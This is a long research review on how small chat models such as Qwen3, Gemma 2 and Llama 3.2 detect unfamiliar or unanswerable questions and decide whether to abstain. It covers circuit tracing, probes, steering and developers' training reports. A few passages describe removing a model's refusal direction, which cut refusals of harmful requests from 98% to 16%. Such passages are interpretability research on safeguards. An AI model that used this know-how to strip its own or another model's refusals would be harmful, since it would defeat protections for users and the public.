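The main reply is that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right and that the intermediate steps found with per-layer transcoders could be artifacts. Per-layer transcoders also have faults. Another post in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy problem, computing absolute values, to show that a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders get better replacement scores, but this doesn't show that their circuits are correct, since the one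 in the artificial model reproduced every output and still had the wrong circuit.

A reader of the researchers' online write-up argued, more practically, that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, a researcher should use a graph to predict what will happen with other names and interventions, then check those predictions. This standard is sensible, but meeting it takes many more prompts than making a single graph.

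Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how relying on one prompt can mislead. Earlier work identified neurons that help GPT-2 Small complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire found relevant features with its cross-layer transcoder, but some promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, unlike the neurons identified earlier. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Features found with a single sentence about Jordan could be just as narrow.

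These doubts make it hard to compare Haiku's apparently compact circuit with the apparently distributed one in Gemma 2 2B. The Haiku graphs came from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, while the forum author used per-layer transcoders with about 426,000. The forum author leaves open whether the difference comes from the models or the tools.

Neither kind of transcoder covers attention, which may be an important part of recognising a name. *Localising recognition* examines how GPT-2 Small distinguishes familiar word pairs, such as "hot dog", from unfamiliar ones, such as "Shark car". One attention head attends almost entirely to the previous word when the pair is familiar, and spreads its attention over several words when it isn't. A neuron in the first layer responds to this difference. The study began with only ten word pairs, and the resulting method also classes some odd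 pairs as familiar, such as "Samsung Davis". Recognising a word pair also differs from recalling facts about a person. Still, circuit-tracer would not explain this head's behaviour. Neuronpedia now hosts a tracer for Qwen3-1.7B that also shows why a feature attends from one position to another, so that model is a good candidate for further work.

### A fair replication

A better replication than the forum one would test the Haiku account on models that can decline to answer, and it would use controls that could realistically fail.

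| | Forum replication | Fair replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base Gemma 2 2B | Chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
| Names | Five pairs, some obviously fictional | About 100 plausible pairs, not used to find the features |
| Features | Active on one famous name, or on three | Active across many known names from different fields |
| Random control | Mostly the same features, or five times as many | Equal number, same layers and positions, no overlap |
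| Steering | Adds Jordan's features to Batkin | Raises and removes familiarity for both kinds of name |
| Outcome | Next word | Whether the full reply abstains |

The available transcoders for Gemma 2 2B were trained on its base version. They may still be usable on the chat model, since Ferrando and colleagues found that directions from the base model affect abstention there. When Friedman and Song edited a single fact, the replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3. Post-training changes a model far more widely, so researchers should measure the score on chat prompts before interpreting any graph. They should also confirm that the unmodified model declines often enough on unknown names to make the experiment worthwhile.

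The two names in each pair of prompts should share a first name and have the same number of tokens, and the question and chat formatting should be identical. The known athletes should come from several sports, to show whether a copied feature transfers familiarity or just the word "basketball". Some of the unknown names should belong to real but obscure people, because a model may detect that a name like Zarkon Helmfist is fictional without any general ability to distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't.

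The random features used as controls should be active on the prompt and about as active as the chosen ones. If the chosen set is so large that few other active features remain, it is too large to test. Drawing five random sets, as Mao and colleagues did, would show how much the result depends on chance. Researchers should also repeat the test with sets of different sizes, since a larger model may need more features for the same effect.

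The four basic steering interventions are adding familiarity to an unknown name, removing it from a known one, adding unfamiliarity to a known name, and removing it from an unknown one. Additions should start at naturally occurring values before moving to stronger ones. To detect a rise in abstention from 30% to 50% with 80% probability, researchers would need about 90 questions per condition, or fewer if they compare the same questions with and without steering.

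Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B both have per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so researchers could run the whole test on each model with both types. If they found familiarity suppressing abstention with only one type, the result would depend on the choice of transcoder. The forum experiments took three to four hours on one A100 graphics card, so computing time should not be a serious obstacle. Most of the work would be choosing the names, labelling the features and grading the replies.

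## Whether small chat models decline by default, and what decides it

No one has yet traced a familiarity circuit in a small chat model, so the best evidence about what these models do by default comes from their replies. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and concluded that Qwen tries to answer unless something makes it decline, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku's default.

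### Separating missing knowledge from recent dates

An easy way to collect questions that a model can't answer is to write them about events after its training data ends. But if all the other questions are easy, the questions it gets wrong will be nearly the same set as the recent ones. A classifier that seems to detect missing knowledge may then only be detecting that a question mentions 2025.

Kazei's solution was to add obscure older facts, which the model probably met in training but is likely to get wrong. The 784 questions comprise 143 well-known older facts, 153 obscure older facts and 488 recent ones, spread over science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B got 62%, 33% and 19% of these right, so the obscure questions did their job. (Kazei dropped a fifth subject, sports, after Qwen got none of 26 trial questions right, including who won the men's French Open in 2023.)

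Kazei then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its reply. Each probe reduces the stream to 16 numbers and fits a boundary between two groups of questions, such as those the model will decline and those it will answer wrongly. Kazei measured accuracy on questions not used to train the probe.

High accuracy alone proves little, because the wording of a question may give the outcome away. Kazei therefore trained four classifiers that have no access to the model's internal state. The simplest uses the words of the question. The others use features such as its length and any year it mentions, then add its subject, and finally whether it is well known, obscure or recent. The important number is the margin:

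margin = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the best prompt-only classifier

The probe was 89.4% accurate at telling Qwen's abstentions from its wrong answers, 7.4 points above the best prompt-only classifier (82.0%). Its lead was only 2.4 points at predicting whether Qwen would be right, and on obscure facts alone it did slightly worse than the prompt-only classifier. Qwen's internal state just before it replies therefore contains a good deal of information about whether it will decline, but little about whether it will be right beyond what can be predicted from the question.

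The probe has a small built-in advantage, since Kazei takes the best result from 29 positions in the network but from only four prompt-only classifiers. With shuffled labels, this advantage averaged 0.6 points and seldom exceeded 1.3, so it can't explain a 7.4-point margin.

### The same accuracy, but different replies

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
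| Right, older facts | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Right, recent facts | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Abstentions as a share of recent questions not answered correctly | 37.4% (147 of 393) | 55.2% (245 of 444) | 97.5% (475 of 487) |

The nearly equal overall accuracy is something of a coincidence. Llama answers far more questions about older facts correctly, but Qwen makes up the difference on recent facts, with 95 right answers to Llama's one. Some of Qwen's correct answers concern OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and Kazei suspects that these facts entered through post-training data. The benchmark's stated cutoff is September 2024 for every model, although Google and Meta had published their reports on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before then. Qwen may therefore be able to recall the answer to a question about 2024 that Llama cannot answer, so attempting it makes more sense for Qwen.

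Llama may also be unusually sensitive to dates. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says the model should call a tool for prompts such as questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. A model trained this way may well decline when it has no tool. Llama 3.2's standard chat format also opens with a line that gives the model's cutoff as December 2023. If Kazei's runs used that format unchanged, every prompt stated the cutoff before the question.

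A recent date is also a different cue from an unfamiliar name. Qwen declined, for example, to say which Taylor Swift album came out on April 19, 2024. Swift's name is very familiar, so a mechanism like Haiku's, which responds to the name, should have led the model to answer.

The older facts are more informative because questions about them lack the cue of a recent date. Qwen declined none of the 156 older questions it failed. For example, it named Konrad Adenauer, not Willy Brandt, as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974. Llama failed 57 older questions, and Kazei's figures imply that it declined about 25 of them, or 44%. The models therefore still differ without recent dates, but Llama's rate on the older questions is less than half the 97.5% figure.

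PopQA comes closest to a test of unfamiliar names. Its questions are generated from Wikidata, and Kazei drew samples of 800 that covered a wide range of popularity. Llama declined 62.9% of them and Qwen 1.7%, compared with 31.5% and 1.2% on TriviaQA. The two models got almost the same share of PopQA right (16.4% for Llama and 15.6% for Qwen, by matching the text of the answer), so Qwen gave a wrong answer to more than 80% of the questions. Llama was right on about a third of the roughly 300 PopQA questions it answered, and Qwen on about a sixth of those it answered, which suggests that Llama declined mainly where it knew less.

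Qwen3-1.7B graded all these replies, and it was lenient about what counted as an abstention. It accepted "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", which is a false statement rather than an admission of ignorance. The second grader, which had web search, classed 38 of Qwen's 147 abstentions as wrong answers, so stricter grading would make Qwen's abstention rate even lower. No second grader has checked Llama's replies, but grading errors seem unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 63%.

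The tests also used Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, whereas the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reasoning as the default. Qwen3 may therefore guess less often, or more often, in ordinary use than in the tests.

### Is attempting an answer Qwen's default?

Kazei also looked for evidence of the default inside Qwen by ranking the features of a last-layer sparse autoencoder on three measures of how closely they were related to abstention. Only feature 2191 was in the top eight on all three. It promotes the word "As", which begins Qwen's usual abstention, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The feature was active on every abstention and on 49% of wrong answers.

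Several other features are markers of style. One promotes official language such as "hereby" and "respectfully". Another promotes "Sorry" and "Oops" and was active on 97% of abstentions, although Qwen doesn't begin its abstentions with those words. Even when Kazei greatly strengthened that feature, none of 60 replies began with an apology.

The same search found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The best candidate responds to words about prizes. It was active on 22% of wrong answers, 1% of right ones and no abstentions, and it responded most to questions about obscure Best Picture winners, on which Qwen does badly. Other candidates were active on right and wrong answers alike. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer in its usual way even when the fact is missing, which produces a wrong answer, and that abstention is a special state that needs a trigger.

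The missing feature is weaker support for this than it seems, because Haiku's arrangement could give the same result. When Haiku gave a wrong title for a Karpathy paper, the features that suppressed declining also help it answer correctly about Michael Jordan, so a search of Haiku for a feature specific to wrong answers might also find none. Qwen's feature for the first word of its abstentions is unsurprising, since any model that often writes a word must represent it somewhere near the output. The two arrangements differ earlier in the network, in whether the tendency to decline is active before any evidence about the question arrives.

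A signal for wrong answers could also exist where Kazei did not look. The search covered one layer and used a dictionary trained on the base model. That dictionary accounts for only about half the variation in the chat model's states at that layer. Ardoin and colleagues used a different method, with prompts designed to elicit made-up facts, and found directions associated with those facts.

Qwen's replies are better evidence. Qwen fails most PopQA questions but declines only 1.7% of the time. If it declined by default unless familiarity stopped it, as in the Haiku account, it should decline often. The Haiku account can fit this result only if Qwen's familiarity signal is active for nearly every name, including names it can recall nothing about. That is possible in a small model, and turning down the familiarity features would test it, but Kazei's explanation is simpler and probably right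 for Qwen.

The claim about Llama 3.2 3B is less well supported. Kazei groups it with Haiku because it declines almost all the recent questions it can't answer, but a high rate doesn't show whether Llama declines by default or whether something about the question makes it decline. Kazei had no dictionary of Llama's features to help distinguish the two. Kazei also puts Gemma 2 in this group, citing Ferrando and colleagues, though their steering mostly showed that signals of unfamiliarity make Gemma decline. The study therefore shows that Qwen and Llama behave very differently, but the difference in mechanism is a guess.

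### Steering towards and away from abstention

Kazei next tested whether the probe's direction can cause abstention. In Qwen, the experiment added the direction once, at the last token of the prompt and after the final layer, then let the model write its reply as usual. The table gives each dose as a multiple of the residual stream's length, and each row covers 30 questions.

| Original reply | Share of new replies that | −1.2× | −0.3× | 0 | +0.3× | +0.9× | +1.8× |
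|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | begin like an abstention | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | are abstentions | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Abstention | are abstentions | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right | are right | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

The gap between the first two rows comes from replies that open like an abstention and then guess anyway. Asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen named Luis Llosa without steering. At +0.9×, it began "As of 2024" and went on to name Miguel Ángel Martínez. (The director was Jacques Audiard.)

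Kazei got similar abstention rates without changing the model's internal state. The model abstained on 37% of the same questions when its reply was forced to begin with "As", and on 27% when it was forced to begin with "No". With 30 questions per test, these rates can't be distinguished from the 30% achieved by steering. The direction seems to determine the first word, and ordinary text prediction produces the rest.

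Steering away from abstention has a larger effect. At −0.3×, only 40% of abstentions remained, and most of the others became wrong answers. Right answers were almost unaffected, so suppressing abstention in Qwen reveals little hidden knowledge.

For comparison, Kazei used three random directions of the same length and a fourth from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At −0.3×, these left 29 or 30 of the 30 abstentions in place, compared with 12 for the real direction. At doses up to +0.9×, they turned at most 13% of wrong answers into abstentions. But at −1.2×, one random direction turned 16 of 30 abstentions into wrong answers. A push longer than the residual stream can evidently change behaviour whatever its direction, so the results at smaller doses are more reliable.

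Gemma 2 2B shows the same danger. Kazei's first experiment on it used doses of 6 to 25 times the length of the stream. At about +6×, 87% of wrong answers became abstentions, compared with Qwen's 30%, but an equal push in the opposite direction also turned 40% of them into abstentions. Kazei repeated the experiment at +0.3× and +0.9×, which converted 30% and 40% of wrong answers, while two random directions converted between 3% and 20%.

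Removing abstentions was much harder in Gemma than in Qwen. At small doses, Gemma kept at least 26 of its 30 abstentions. This difference may be due to where Kazei steered each model, rather than to declining being more deeply built into Gemma. Kazei steered Gemma at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could undo the change, but steered Qwen at its last layer.

The Llama results are hardly usable. Only 12 recent questions had wrong answers that steering could turn into abstentions, and even the weakest steering vector had more than twice the norm of Llama's residual stream. At nearly eight times the residual stream's norm, steering in either direction made most of the wrong answers look like abstentions.

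Steering with the single feature for "As" changed Qwen's first word more efficiently than steering with the probe's direction. At a strength of 750, or 0.46× the stream's length, all 30 wrong answers in one test began like abstentions. But the feature's natural activity is much lower, averaging 93 on wrong answers and 268 on abstentions. If a unit of activity corresponds to a unit of steering strength, as in most such dictionaries, matching that difference takes a strength of about 175. Adding 200 changed none of the 30 first words in that test. In a second test, on 201 other wrong answers, about the same strength produced an abstention-like first word 40% of the time. The feature probably contributes to Qwen's abstentions but doesn't decide them on its own.

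None of these experiments can show whether the model abstains by default, because they intervene at or near the end of the network, after the model has combined most of its evidence about the question.

### The size control

Qwen3-1.7B is the smallest of the three models and Llama 3.2 3B the largest, so size could explain the contrast between them. Kazei checked this with Qwen3-4B by predicting from each model's internal state whether it would answer a PopQA question correctly. For each model, Kazei drew 30 samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and averaged the margins.

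| | Parameters | PopQA questions declined | Margin for predicting correctness | Range over 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 billion | 1.7% | +4.4 points | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 4 billion | 1.6% | +5.8 points | 2.3 to 11.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 62.9% | +24.9 points | 20.6 to 29.0 |

Within the Qwen family, a model 2.4 times as large had a margin 1.4 points higher, an increase of about 1.1 points per doubling in size. At that rate, a Qwen model as large as Llama 3.2 3B would have a margin of about 5.4 points, far below Llama's 24.9. Kazei infers that the difference comes from model family or post-training, not size.

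The column on declining is more relevant to whether models decline by default. Kazei reports it only in an appendix, but it directly compares a larger and a smaller Qwen model. The larger model guesses as often as the smaller one.

However, the size control is a weak test of whether abstention improves with capability, because the larger model was not noticeably better at recalling these facts. Qwen3-4B answered only 14.8% of the PopQA questions correctly, about the same as Qwen3-1.7B.

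The margins also exaggerate the difference between the families. Kazei repeated the comparison without the abstentions, to check that the probe wasn't just detecting when Llama would decline. Llama's margin was still 20.8 points and Qwen3-1.7B's was 3.3. But the probes were similarly accurate, at 82.4% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen. Most of the difference in margin came from the prompt-only classifiers, which reached 61.6% for Llama and 75.9% for Qwen. The wording of a question predicts Qwen's success quite well, which leaves less for the probe to add.

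The arithmetic suggests that Llama's lower baseline accounts for about four fifths of the difference between its margin and Qwen's on PopQA, although Kazei argues that the baseline does not explain Llama's larger margin. The difference could still be real. The margin can't show whether Qwen's internal state contains little beyond what the wording reveals, or contains real information about what Qwen knows that happens to coincide with the wording.

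A small sample could have lowered Llama's baseline, because a word-based classifier needs many examples and Llama gave fewer right answers to train on once Kazei removed the abstentions. But in the main comparison, Qwen3-4B had almost the same number of successes as Llama (129 and 131), and its margin was still small.

Other results support a real advantage for Llama. On TriviaQA without abstentions, its probe was about five points more accurate than Qwen's, which accounts for more than half the difference in margins. Llama's probes also transfer between question sets. Kazei trained probes on each of the three sets and tested them unchanged on the other two. On average, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's did worse than that baseline. Llama 3.2 3B probably has a more general signal of whether it knows an answer,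 though comparing 24.9 with 4.4 overstates how much better that signal is.

### What developers report about training models to decline

Kazei's explanation for the contrast rests on Meta's factuality training, so the details of that training matter.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's method, which starts with a passage from the pretraining data. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage and answers it several times. It then checks each answer against the passage and rates how informative the answer is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which Meta uses as a training example. The stated aim is for the model to "know what it knows" rather than to learn new facts in post-training.

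This procedure targets facts the model has seen but failed to learn, including facts about famous people. It could discourage mistakes like Haiku's about Karpathy, where the model recognizes the name but doesn't know the answer. A model can follow such examples reliably only if something in its internal state indicates whether it knows the fact, and Kazei suggests that this is why Llama's correctness signal is stronger. The procedure explains the 97.5% on recent events less directly, because its questions all come from pretraining text. Training on when to use tools, or the date in the chat format, may explain it better.

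The report also predates Llama 3.2. Meta published it in July 2024, with results for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether Meta repeated the procedure for the 3-billion-parameter model, reused examples from a larger one or did something else. Reused examples would teach the small model to decline what the larger one didn't know, but would leave out many facts that only the small one lacks.

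Gemma 2 also had some training to decline, as Ferrando and colleagues noted. Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), doesn't describe the procedure but says the idea came from Google's larger Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), post-training raised the rate at which the model correctly hedged on unanswerable prompts from 0% to 70%. One kind of unanswerable prompt asks a question about a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer. Training on such prompts might not teach a model much about unfamiliar names.

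The *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions hallucination only when discussing answers based on retrieved documents, where rewards encourage the model to keep to the sources. It describes no training to decline for lack of knowledge. Some rewards could even discourage declining. For certain tasks, another model scores each reply against a reference answer. If "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score. The report doesn't specify how the scorer treats abstentions, and developers don't list everything they do, so this is only a possible cause.

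Both small Qwen models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, are post-trained mainly by imitation. They first learn from replies written by larger Qwen3 models, then adjust their word probabilities to match those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. This shared recipe makes the size comparison cleaner, but it may also hide an effect of size. The small models learn to attempt questions that the teacher can answer, without necessarily learning the facts. Two models trained to match the same teacher could therefore guess equally often even if the larger one were better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

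Google similarly trained Gemma 2 2B partly on replies written by a larger model, so its examples of declining may reflect gaps in the larger model's knowledge. This might help explain why Gemma declines less consistently than Llama, although nobody has tested the idea.

### Declining before post-training

The argument so far assumes that post-training creates the default, but some of the difference could already exist in the base models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested this assumption for harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful instructions in a dialogue format to three base models, the smallest of which, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models.

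In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding a direction taken from the chat model made the base model refuse more, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism these two base models already had.

One explanation is that the pretraining data included conversations with ChatGPT or other AI assistants. The researchers tested this with LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction did not stop them. According to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of the requests with a plain dialogue format and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful assistant. The prompt evidently has a large effect on how often a base model refuses.

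Refusing a harmful request may have little in common with admitting ignorance, though. *Two Refusals or One?* finds that the directions for the two behaviours in a Llama model are almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.049. Removing the direction for harmful requests cut those refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention changed little, from 82% to 88%. The results of Kissane and colleagues are therefore a reason to check base models for abstention, but they don't show that it begins there.

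Researchers could test whether Meta's post-training explains the difference by giving PopQA questions to the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B in the same dialogue format. If the Llama base model already declined much more often than the Qwen one, post-training could not be the whole explanation. If both almost always guessed, post-training would be a more likely explanation.

The evidence on size is also limited. The models span only 1.7 to about 4 billion parameters, and the only within-family comparison involves a family that hardly ever declines. A tendency to guess can therefore persist as model size increases, at least over this range, but the comparison doesn't test whether a family that tends to decline would still do so at smaller sizes.

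Llama 3.2 1B could help answer that, but Kazei did not test it. Meta also developed this model, which is about a third the size of Llama 3.2 3B, and testing it on PopQA would take little work. A rate near 63% would suggest that Meta's training also works at 1 billion parameters. A much lower rate would suggest that size matters, unless Meta trained the two models differently. Similar rates would not show whether the smaller model declines the right questions, so the comparison should also record each model's accuracy on the questions it answers.

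## Recognising that a question has no answer and answering anyway, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters

A model that guesses may have no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it may have one and answer anyway. Kazei's probe margins do not show which is true of Qwen3-1.7B. If larger models abstain better, they could be detecting the problem better, acting on it better, or both. Du and Hu measured detection and action separately. Their detection measurements covered 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

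The main questions are about impossible mathematics and code, not unfamiliar entities. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another asks what Python returns for `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error because numbers have no such method. No model can answer these questions correctly by giving a value, whereas a name is unfamiliar only to a model that has not learned about it. A larger model could improve on impossible questions just by getting better at mathematics, so the size at which detection becomes reliable may not be the same for names. The finding that a model can have a clear signal that a question has no answer and still answer it is more likely to apply to names too.

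### One direction per model

Du and Hu used a language model to write 800 pairs of mathematics questions in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python questions in 8. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but it is valid in only one of them. For example, one question might involve an ordinary division and the other a division by zero. Prompt length barely helps to distinguish the valid questions from the invalid ones.

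For each model, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. Using half of the answerable prompts, they found the 100 directions along which these states vary most and removed those components from every state. This strips out much of the variation due to topic and wording. They then took the difference between the two group averages:

d = (μ_unanswerable − μ_answerable) / ‖μ_unanswerable − μ_answerable‖

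score(x) = cos(r(x), d)

Here r(x) is what remains of the state for prompt x. The cosine is 1 if r(x) points the same way as d and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if r(x) is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the score is 0.6. The AUC (also called the AUROC) is computed on prompts that were not used to find d.

### Detection across sizes

The mean AUC over the 11 models and both subjects was 0.939. On mathematics, it was 0.880 for SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model, and 0.993 for Qwen3-32B. The values in between do not rise steadily. An appendix breaks down the results for an earlier set of models, including these six:

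| Model | All impossible maths | Division by zero | Inverse of a singular matrix | Undefined trigonometry | Python index and key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.880 | 0.994 | 0.616 | 0.854 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.908 | 0.997 | 0.554 | 0.792 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.839 | 0.699 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.952 | 0.994 | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.861 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.978 |
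| Mistral Small 24B | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.674 | 0.924 |

Every model detects division by zero almost perfectly, probably because the zero is visible in the prompt. A singular matrix, which has no inverse, is harder to detect because it requires checking something like whether one row is a multiple of another. SmolLM2 and Mistral 7B are barely better than chance at this, while the two largest models in the table do well. Size seems to help most when the problem is harder to recognise. Trigonometry doesn't fit that pattern, since the smallest model beats the largest, but each mathematics category has only 50 pairs, so the individual figures are noisy.

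Within a model family, detection seems to improve with size and then reach a ceiling. In the table, Qwen's score rises from 0.953 at 7 billion parameters to 0.987 at 14 billion. The newer Qwen3 models score 0.992 at 8 billion, 0.988 at 14 billion and 0.993 at 32 billion. With scores this close to 1, the test can't show whether the larger Qwen3 models recognise subtler problems.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found a similar plateau in their study of factual recall, *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would recall a fact about a film, football player, city or song. They counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true.

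| Family | Parameters | AUC on test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.551 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.842 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.857 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.903 |

The smallest Pythia model has almost no usable signal, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model has about as much as a model over eight times its size. At least for Pythia, the threshold lies between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B falls near the top of that untested range.

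These probes predict something more specific than familiarity with a name. In Tamoyan and colleagues' data, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute correctly and got at least one wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 entities. A signal based only on the name would be wrong about some facts for each of those entities. However, the task is easier than it sounds, because the labels contrast fairly likely answers with very unlikely ones. An answer token ranked 400th counts towards "known", even though the model would hardly ever produce it.

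The evidence for improvement beyond 10 billion parameters is mixed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction that separates trivia questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong also does so for other kinds of question. They describe the signal as strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. The direction's AUC was higher in Llama 3.3 70B than in Llama 3.1 8B for the countries of cities (0.880 against 0.732) and Olympic medals (0.770 against 0.680), but slightly lower for birth years (0.708 against 0.722).

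Mistral 7B also reached 0.880 on cities, and Qwen 2.5 7B did better than the 70-billion-parameter model on birth years. The largest model clearly beat all the others only on medals. The two Llama models may also differ in post-training, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues label only the larger one "Instruct".

Their results also limit what anyone can infer about names from results on mathematics. The direction learned from trivia was close to useless on mathematical word problems, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.601. Du and Hu tried the reverse transfer, from impossible mathematics to false-premise questions, and got AUCs from 0.59 to 0.90 depending on the model. Some models may have a signal that something is wrong with a question, partly shared between these two kinds of question, but it is not necessarily the signal for failing to remember something.

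### Why a clear signal may not change the reply

Du and Hu propose that the models give confident wrong answers because the signal exists but does not feed into the refusal mechanism. To test this, they computed the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which earlier research had identified as controlling safety refusals. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087, so the two are about 85 degrees apart. On mathematics and code respectively, the cosines were 0.052 and 0.048 for SmolLM2 and 0.098 and 0.037 for Llama 3.3 70B, so larger models show no sign of closer alignment.

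The average cosine was higher, at 0.240, when they skipped the step that removes the main variation among answerable prompts. They attribute most of that overlap to topic, format and sentence structure.

This is a weak test of whether the model can act on the signal, though. A good reply to the cotangent question is "undefined", which is an answer, not a refusal. In four models that Du and Hu examined more closely, none of the 50 impossible prompts per model and subject produced a plain "I cannot answer". *Two Refusals or One?* found that harmful-request refusal and ordinary abstention have nearly unrelated directions in a Llama model. One would therefore expect a low cosine with safety refusal even in a model that handles impossible questions well.

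For a more relevant comparison, Du and Hu used the model's own behaviour, contrasting impossible questions where the reply recognised the problem with those where the model answered anyway. The resulting behaviour direction had a mean cosine of about 0.40 with the impossibility direction, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59 across three models. Including a fourth model, whose labels were checked less, lowers the mean to 0.38. The true alignment is probably closer, because each behaviour direction comes from about 50 replies and noise tends to lower a cosine.

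Another possible explanation, besides a mismatch between directions, is that the signal feeds into the reply but has to pass a high threshold before the model objects. Results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are consistent with this. Some of their models occasionally replied "I don't know" although the prompt called for an answer, and those questions scored even lower on the correctness direction than the questions the models answered wrongly. If such a threshold exists, two models with equally good detection could differ greatly in how often they object.

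### Acting on the signal in four models

Du and Hu's closer study of four models gives some direct evidence on action. The first two rows below count the impossible questions on which the unsteered model recognised the problem. The remaining rows give the largest effect of steering along the impossibility direction, in percentage points above the effect of a random direction.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
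|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised impossible maths | 21 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 24 of 48 | 28 of 48 |
| Recognised impossible code | 15 of 49 | 27 of 50 | 17 of 43 | 23 of 48 |
| Maths: objects to a valid question | +17 | +33 | +20 | +7 |
| Maths: answers an impossible one | +48 | +38 | +42 | +21 |
| Code: objects to a valid question | +35 | +35 | +22 | +37 |
| Code: answers an impossible one | +40 | +44 | +24 | +52 |

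Better detection is not associated with better action in these four models. Mistral 7B has the lowest detection score on mathematics (0.909), yet it recognised the problem in its replies about as often as Qwen3-14B, which has a detection score of 0.988, and more often than the other two. The two Qwen3 models allow the only comparison within a family. The larger one recognised about 8 percentage points more of the impossible questions in both subjects, although its internal detection on mathematics was no better. This is consistent with an improvement in action alone, but with fewer than 50 questions per test, the difference could easily be chance.

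Du and Hu steered the models by adding or subtracting the direction at every step of the reply. They counted only questions where the unsteered reply was already appropriate, so a change meant that the model had started objecting to a valid question or answering an impossible one. Ten of the 16 effects on mathematics and code were between +33 and +52 points, so the direction can clearly influence whether these models object.

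The weaker effects do not follow model size either. Qwen3-14B has the strongest result in the table on code and the weakest on mathematics. Du and Hu suggest that models differ in how much steering they can take before their output breaks down. At one of the stronger steering strengths, about 10% of Mistral's replies were degenerate, compared with 32% to 46% for the others.

The smallest dose was five standard deviations of the states' natural spread along the direction, and the largest was 40. If the scores in each group followed a normal curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.939 would put the group averages only about two standard deviations apart. The experiments therefore don't show how much the signal contributes at its ordinary strength. This calls for caution because, in Che and Li's experiments on familiarity features in Gemma 2 2B, values in the natural range had little effect.

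The effects also depend on who grades the replies. Du and Hu used a language model to help label them, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second pass rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes in Mistral's replies about code, typically because the model had answered normally and then added an irrelevant warning, but the largest effect for that test did not change. The Qwen3-8B labels got no corrections from a second pass. An earlier version of the analysis used keyword searches, and switching to the new labels reduced 17 of the 24 effects across mathematics, code and factual questions. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of the remaining effects, given their size, but small differences between models mean little.

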